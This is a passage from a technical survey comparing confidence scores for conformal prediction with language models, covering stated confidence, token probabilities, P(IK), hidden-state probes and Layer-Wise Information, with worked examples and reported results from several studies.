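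AUROC here compares the models' own answers to different questions. Kim and Kang also tested a comparison closer to the ranking inside a prediction set, by asking for confidence in a reference answer and in another model's wrong answer to the same question. The right answer got more confidence in 32% of pairs, less in 22% and the same in 46%. With ties counted as half, stated confidence ranked the right answer first 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

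In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability. Gemma 3 4B answered only 16% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.50 for token probability. The researchers could not extract a confidence from some replies, which would leave a conformal method without a score.

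Larger models may state their confidence more reliably. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found this tendency among open-weight models in a clinical study also called *Mind the Gap*, though semantic entropy performed best overall. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 TriviaQA questions. The models' stated confidences had AUROCs of 94% and 96%, while agreement with three further samples reached only 79% and 77%.

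Those figures are impressive for closed models, but they are based on eight wrong answers from Claude and nine from DeepSeek. The models rated only their own answers, so the test provides little evidence of how they would rank rejected candidates. The study also reports a "P(True)", which is a number the model writes in a second reply, not a token probability. Rewording the request for that number moved it across a cut-off of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers, so changing the wording requires recalibration.

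### Round numbers and the threshold

Models tend to state their confidence as one of a few round numbers, which produces many ties, as sample frequencies do. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) asked for confidence on a scale from 1 to 9 and rarely got less than 7, even on datasets where the models did badly, so such a scale has about three values in practice.

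In this invented example, there are 99 calibration questions with four options each, and a model states its confidence in every option. The target is 90% coverage, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

| Stated confidence | Score | Right options | Running total | Share of wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 40 | 40 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 30 | 70 | 15% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 25 | 95 | 35% |
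| 50% or less | 0.50 or more | 4 | 99 | 40% |

The 90th score is 0.20, so the sets keep every option rated 80% or higher. They include about 96% of right answers and 60% of wrong options, so the average set has 0.96 + 3 × 0.60 = 2.76 options. Any target from 71% to 95% gives the same threshold, so lowering the target to 75% would not make the sets smaller.

Breaking the ties at random would admit about four fifths of the options rated 80%, bringing coverage to about 90% and the average set size to about 2.5 options.

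Overconfidence alone does no harm here, because only the order of the scores matters. A user with access to logits could avoid most ties by averaging the percentages the model could state, weighted by their token probabilities, but stated confidence would then be another logit-based score.

### Guarantees for single claims

Conformal methods for long answers often use stated confidence, because these answers aren't chosen from a short list of options. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split a response into claims, give each a confidence score, delete those below a threshold and merge the rest into a shorter response. With an allowed error rate of 20%, all the remaining claims are correct in at least 80% of responses, on average.

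To set the threshold, they find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim from each calibration response. Suppose a response contains true claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 and a false one with 0.80. The cut-off has to be just above 0.80, which also removes the true claim at 0.70. The usual conformal quantile of these cut-offs then becomes the threshold for new responses.

Confident false claims can therefore cause the method to delete true claims too. With 24 calibration responses and a 20% error rate, the threshold is the 20th smallest cut-off. If five responses contain a false claim at the highest score the model states, the threshold has to exceed that score, and the method deletes every claim in every new response. Mohri and Hashimoto break such ties with tiny random noise, which lets some top-rated claims survive, true or false.

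The method was tested on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets, covering biographies, Google search queries and maths problems. GPT-4 also split the answers into claims, which were checked by hand, and merged the claims that remained after filtering. One score was the confidence GPT-4 stated for a claim. The other was how many of five further responses contained the claim, with stated confidence used to break ties.

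Both scores balanced correctness and detail reasonably well, but frequency looked particularly good. It raised the share of entirely correct biographies from about a quarter to 80% while keeping about half the claims. On the search queries, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct responses by about 15 points. The calibration sets were small, and correctness varied between random splits with a standard deviation of about nine points.

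Later work still uses scores that the model itself states for claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) studies these scores alongside separate models that check whether a reference text supports each claim.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) directly compares stated and logit-based scores in a conformal method. Llama 3.3 70B wrote biographies, and GPT-4o scored each claim, either by stating a confidence from 0 to 1 or through its token probabilities for a true-or-false judgement. The stated scores again fell on a few values, so the researchers added random noise of up to 0.01 in either direction.

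Both scores met the target error rates, as expected. With Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, the token probabilities gave slightly more factual responses at strict targets. The two scores were about equally useful with the researchers' own method, which samples whole responses that pass a calibrated threshold instead of deleting claims. Because GPT-4o judged another model's text, ownership bias had little chance to affect the stated scores. A model that scores its own claims might show a larger difference.

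## Can the score be read from the model's internal states?

Stated confidence and token probability both come from a model's output, which instruction tuning changes directly. The model's internal states before that output may contain better information about whether an answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for this. It found a direction in base models' internal states that is associated with high stated confidence. Adding this direction to the internal states of the instruction-tuned versions changed their stated confidence in all three model families tested. Tuning had therefore not erased the signal, and the overconfidence may come from how the tuned model turns it into words. However, the test did not show that the direction tracks correctness.

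### How to train a probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a new list of numbers for the token, called its activations or hidden state. The model computes each logit as a weighted sum of the last layer's numbers, so the logits of A, B, C and D are just four such sums. Another weighted sum might predict better whether the answer is right, and a self-knowledge probe is an attempt to find one:

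1. Run the model on questions with known answers, and record the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token.
2. Label each case 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Fit a small classifier to the labels, usually p = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Use 1 − p as the nonconformity score, and set the conformal threshold on other labelled questions.

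*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) describes an early method from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell in 2023. They recorded a middle layer's activations while the model processed an output, labelled the outputs true or false by hand, and trained a small neural network to tell them apart. Semantic entropy probes, introduced in 2024, use the hidden state to predict how much sampled answers would vary in meaning. They need no correctness labels and, once trained, no repeated sampling. But like sampling, they miss wrong answers that the model repeats consistently.

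### P(IK), the probability that "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained base models to estimate, before proposing any answer, whether they could answer a question. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". They added one output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model with it, whereas a probe leaves the model's weights unchanged.

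They made the training labels by sampling 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which made the target P(IK) about 0.67. The table gives the AUROC of their 52-billion-parameter model, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four tasks.

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on four tasks |
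|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Arithmetic | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| LAMBADA (completing a passage) | 60.6% | 85.3% |
| Writing Python functions | 68.7% | 88.1% |
| GSM8K maths problems | 62.4% | 75.2% |

The trivia-trained version transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks. It was also often miscalibrated on new tasks, mostly because its P(IK) values were too low. For a conformal score, this miscalibration matters less than the fact that P(IK) ranks examples poorly on LAMBADA and GSM8K.

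P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. On questions that only the first model got right, the first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 and the second's was 0.409. On questions that only the second got right, the first model's average was 0.408 and the second's was 0.477. Each model's score therefore contains some information about its own knowledge, but the differences are only about 0.06, which suggests that general difficulty accounts for much of the score.

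P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant reference material. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, adding an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised it from 18% to 78%. The model had seen no such articles during its P(IK) training.

### Scoring a question or scoring an answer

Because P(IK) gives one number per question, all four options of a multiple-choice question would get the same score, and a threshold would keep either all of them or none. It is suited to deciding when to abstain, and it could also be an input to a threshold that varies between questions, as in the methods of Kiyani and Cherian.

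A prediction set needs a score for each candidate. One way to get these scores is to append each option to the question, run the model on each combination, and read the hidden state at the option's last token. The probe's training data should then include options the model would reject, because a probe trained only on the model's own answers has no examples of the other wrong options it must keep out of the set. CP-OPT avoids the separate runs by computing a score for every option from a single hidden state and the option logits.

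High accuracy on whole questions can also come from a surface feature such as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted this better than chance, so the study repeated the test after removing the effect of length from the hidden states.

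*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model's eventual answer would be right. The probe read the hidden states of the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the reply, before the model had stated an answer. Its AUROC was 75.8%, compared with 64.1% for a classifier that used only the words. Across questions, the hidden states did not beat every method that reads the visible text, but some signal remained between two answers to the same question, which is closer to the comparison a prediction set requires. The AUROCs are based on only 45 wrong answers, and looped models are unusual because they reuse the same layers several times.

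### Acting only when the probe is confident

Ashok and May trained linear probes to predict what a model would do from its internal state at the last token of the input. For Llama 3.1 8B, they used the 18th of 32 layers. In their main test, the model would normally write an explanation before choosing a label, and the probe predicted that label before the model had written anything. If the probe was confident, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the explanation. Otherwise, the model wrote the explanation and chose a label as usual.

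The probe's predictions counted as confident if they scored above a cut-off, set at the lowest value above which at least 90% of its predictions on labelled validation questions were right. Over 27 text classification datasets, the method cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. In a test with unanswerable questions, the probe predicted whether the model would decline to answer. It was confident on 44% of questions in one dataset and 15% in another, and more than 90% of those predictions were right.

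Ashok and May describe their rule as giving a provable guarantee, but unlike split conformal prediction, it controls accuracy among the questions the probe handles and has no correction for a small sample. If only ten validation questions lie above a cut-off, a probe that is right 75% of the time has about a 24% chance of getting at least nine of them right and passing.

The probes predict the model's behaviour rather than whether its answers are correct, which is a larger problem for a nonconformity score. They can predict that the model will answer B even when B is wrong. Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, but these failed.

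### True, false or neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a probe with only two labels must classify a statement as true or false even when the model has no information about it. They collected true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. They labelled the added statements "neither" because no model can have learned whether they are true.

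The sAwMIL probe examines the hidden state of every token in a statement, because the useful signal may not be in the last token. Three linear classifiers each separate one class (true, false or neither) from the other two, and a softmax combines their outputs into three probabilities. Conformal prediction then turns these probabilities into a set of labels.

The tests covered 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, including chat versions. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even with conformal prediction added, and they transferred poorly between the three subjects. sAwMIL transferred best. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth is not the same as evidence of falsehood. However, all the statements described simple relations between two things, and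 a statement about an invented city may not resemble a fact that the model has half learned.

To use such a probe for question answering, one could turn each option into a statement and keep the options whose label set includes "true". A four-option question gives one true statement and three false ones. If the threshold is calibrated on all the statements together, the sets could reach 90% coverage by containing the correct label for every false statement but only 60% of the true ones (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9). To cover 90% of right answers, one has to set the threshold using only the right answers' scores.

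### Layer-Wise Information

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang and colleagues compute a score from the internal states without training a probe. They take the hidden state at each layer ℓ and apply the step that normally turns the last layer into token probabilities. This gives a probability p_ℓ for every token at every layer. For a sampled answer y with T tokens, they compute

H_ℓ(y | x) = −(1/T) Σ_t log p_ℓ(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

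They repeat this with the question x removed, written ∅, and add up the differences over the layers:

LI(x → y) = Σ_ℓ [H_ℓ(y | ∅) − H_ℓ(y | x)]

Layer-Wise Information (LI) is high when the question makes the answer more probable at many layers. Suppose a model has three layers and the answer is one token. If its probabilities are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80 with the question and 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 without it, the differences in log probability are 0, 1.10 and 1.16, and LI is their sum, 2.26. The last layer's term uses ordinary token probabilities, so LI is partly a logit-based score. Subtracting the log probability without the question may cancel some of a model's general preference for a particular answer letter.

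LI makes up only half of the final score. Wang and colleagues rescale it so that, among the samples for each question, the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest about 1. They average the rescaled values over the samples that give the same answer a, which yields F_LI(a), and combine this with the answer's share of the samples, F_f(a):

s(x, a) = 1 − [0.5 F_LI(a) + 0.5 F_f(a)]

When answers are single letters, the rescaling gives the letter with the highest LI a value of about 1 and the letter with the lowest a value of 0, whether the difference between them is large or tiny. LI then helps to rank the answers to one question but contains little information about which questions are hard. This is a problem because one conformal threshold applies to all questions.

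The published formula can give a unanimous answer a worse score than a divided one. If all 20 samples are the letter B, they all have the same LI, which the formula rescales to 0, so B scores 0.5. A letter with only 11 of 20 samples but the highest LI scores about 0.22, which is much better. Polarised chat models often give unanimous answers, so this could matter unless the code handles those answers differently.

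Wang and colleagues tested five chat-tuned models: Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Vicuna 13B. When calibration and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro, the prediction sets missed the right answer on 8.7%, 16.9% and 23.7% of questions at target error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The guarantee holds, but with many calibration questions and no ties, the last figure should be very close to 30%. The lower miss rate suggests many tied scores, which unanimous answers would produce.

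The main test calibrates on one MMLU-Pro subject and tests on another, following SConU's protocol. Most questions have ten options.

| Model | Missed answers, SConU-Pro | Missed answers, LI | Set size, SConU-Pro | Set size, LI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.3% | 12.8% | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 2.18 | 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.6% | 11.0% | 2.03 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 11.4% | 2.10 | 1.74 |
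| Vicuna 13B | 14.8% | 12.3% | 2.24 | 1.87 |

Sets that are smaller and also miss fewer answers are a real improvement. The gain was smaller when the subject stayed the same. On MedMCQA's medical questions at a 30% error rate, sets shrank from 1.70 options to 1.63 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 1.64 to 1.58 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gain was larger on TriviaQA, where sets shrank from 2.30 answers to 1.98 for Qwen and from 2.24 to 1.92 for Llama.

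Wang and colleagues say that LI does not restore a formal guarantee when the subject changes. They do not give the target error rate for the results in the table, so it is unclear whether the 12% miss rate met the target. The sets are also surprisingly small compared with those in the tests of CP-OPT, where Llama 3 8B needed about 2.5 of the four options on ordinary MMLU, although coverage there was higher.

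The experiments don't show how much the internal states contributed. The score combines LI with sample agreement, and no test uses LI alone or removes it. The published results compare the method with entropy-based scores and SConU-Pro, but not with LAC on the option probabilities, the obvious alternative for someone with access to the model's weights.

### Do probes beat token probabilities?

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of internal and output signals under the same conditions. They trained a linear probe on each to predict whether a model's answer was right, using seven datasets of open, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Four of their five models were instruction-tuned.

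The table gives AUROCs. The first column is an average over all five models, with training and test questions from the same dataset. The other two columns are for Qwen3 8B, the only model not used in an instruction-tuned version. In the second column, the test questions come from a different dataset but are the same type as the training questions. In the third, they are a different type.

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same type | New type |
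|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 82.8% | 79.7% | 64.0% |
| Last token's hidden state, last layer | 81.9% | 79.2% | 60.3% |
| Ten largest token probabilities | 75.3% | 63.9% | 58.8% |
| Largest token probability | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.1% |
| Internal variance | 75.6% | 76.0% | 74.6% |

On familiar questions, scores read from hidden states outperformed the largest token probability by about 25 points, but this baseline was weak. Srey and colleagues averaged the probabilities over the whole reply. They asked for multiple-choice replies in the form "Answer: B", so the predictable opening reduced the effect of the letter's probability on the average. A probe on the ten largest probabilities closed most of the gap. The comparison therefore does not show that hidden states would outperform a softmax over the option letters.

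The advantage also shrank on new types of question. "Internal variance", which combines token entropy with two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers, transferred much better than the hidden states themselves. Results for Gemma 3 12B were broadly similar, though the ranking of individual signals changed.

In longer text, probes on hidden states could do worse than a measure that needs no training. Srey and colleagues trained probes on 256 claims from biographies and tested them on other biographies and on eight other sets of texts, on subjects such as books, cities and films.

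| Model | Hidden state, biographies | Token entropy, biographies | Hidden state, other texts | Token entropy, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.1% | 69.1% | 59.4% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 75.6% | 56.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.2% | 66.9% | 62.0% | 68.2% |

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tuned model's hidden states to recover the base model's probabilities. It trains a linear map from the tuned model's last-layer hidden states to those of the base model on the same text, applies the base model's final step to the mapped states, and averages the resulting probabilities of the answer's tokens. The method needs no correctness labels. On TriviaQA, it cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.173 to 0.039 and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.341 to 0.139.

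For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the map and ordinary temperature scaling with labels had nearly the same ECE (0.034 and 0.031), but the map had a much lower Brier score (0.150 versus 0.202). Since calibration was so similar, the mapped probabilities probably separated right answers from wrong ones better. This advantage did not hold on TriviaQA, where temperature scaling had the lower Brier score (0.170 versus 0.185). Tan and colleagues did not build prediction sets.

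### When the questions change

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) offers a reason why probes transfer poorly across tasks. Linear probes trained on seven datasets had weights pointing in nearly unrelated directions, and probes transferred worse the less similar their directions were. Transfer also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts at the fourth layer or later were almost perfect on similar facts. But on statements containing "not", probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near zero, meaning they nearly always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes from middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

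Larger models may have more consistent internal signals. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones in six topics. The probes carried over in none of the topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 3.1 8B, five for the Llama 3.1 70B base model and all six for its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning did not damage the signal, at least in the 70B model.

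Transfer can also succeed between related tasks. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a small neural network on hidden states to decide when a model should abandon a maths problem. When trained on GSM8K and tested on olympiad problems, the network did almost as well as one trained on olympiad problems. It beat all the baselines both in this direction and in the reverse. But both datasets are maths, so they are much more alike than trivia and programming.

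The effect of poor transfer depends on which labelled questions come from a different domain. If someone trains a probe on trivia but calibrates the threshold on medical questions, average coverage on new medical questions still holds, but the prediction sets can get larger. With four options and 90% coverage, a score that always ranks the correct answer last produces sets of 3.9 options on average, which is larger than a random score produces. If the threshold also comes from trivia, coverage on medical questions can fall below the target.

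### Labels, weights and updates

Like CP-OPT, a probe needs labelled questions separate from those used to set the threshold. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 training examples were often enough for a useful AUROC. Someone with 500 labelled questions could train on 200 and calibrate on 300. At a 90% target, calibrating on 300 questions instead of all 500 would raise the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets from about 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points. This small increase is worth accepting if the probe makes the prediction sets noticeably smaller.

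The user also needs the model's weights, or at least its hidden states, which providers of closed models do not normally share. To get around this, Srey and colleagues fed claims written by one model into a second, open model and probed the second. For text written by Qwen3 8B, the best probe on Qwen3 4B averaged 69.4% AUROC outside the training biographies, compared with 68.7% for the best probe on Qwen3 8B. Such a probe could score a closed model's answers, but it measures how the second model processes the text rather than the first model's knowledge.

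A new version of the model changes the hidden states, so the probe's old weights w may no longer give a useful score. Recalibrating the threshold would restore average coverage, but only retraining the probe could restore small prediction sets. If the developer updates the model every few weeks, retraining each time means recording new activations, labelling the new model's answers if the probe was trained on the model's own answers, and then setting a new threshold.
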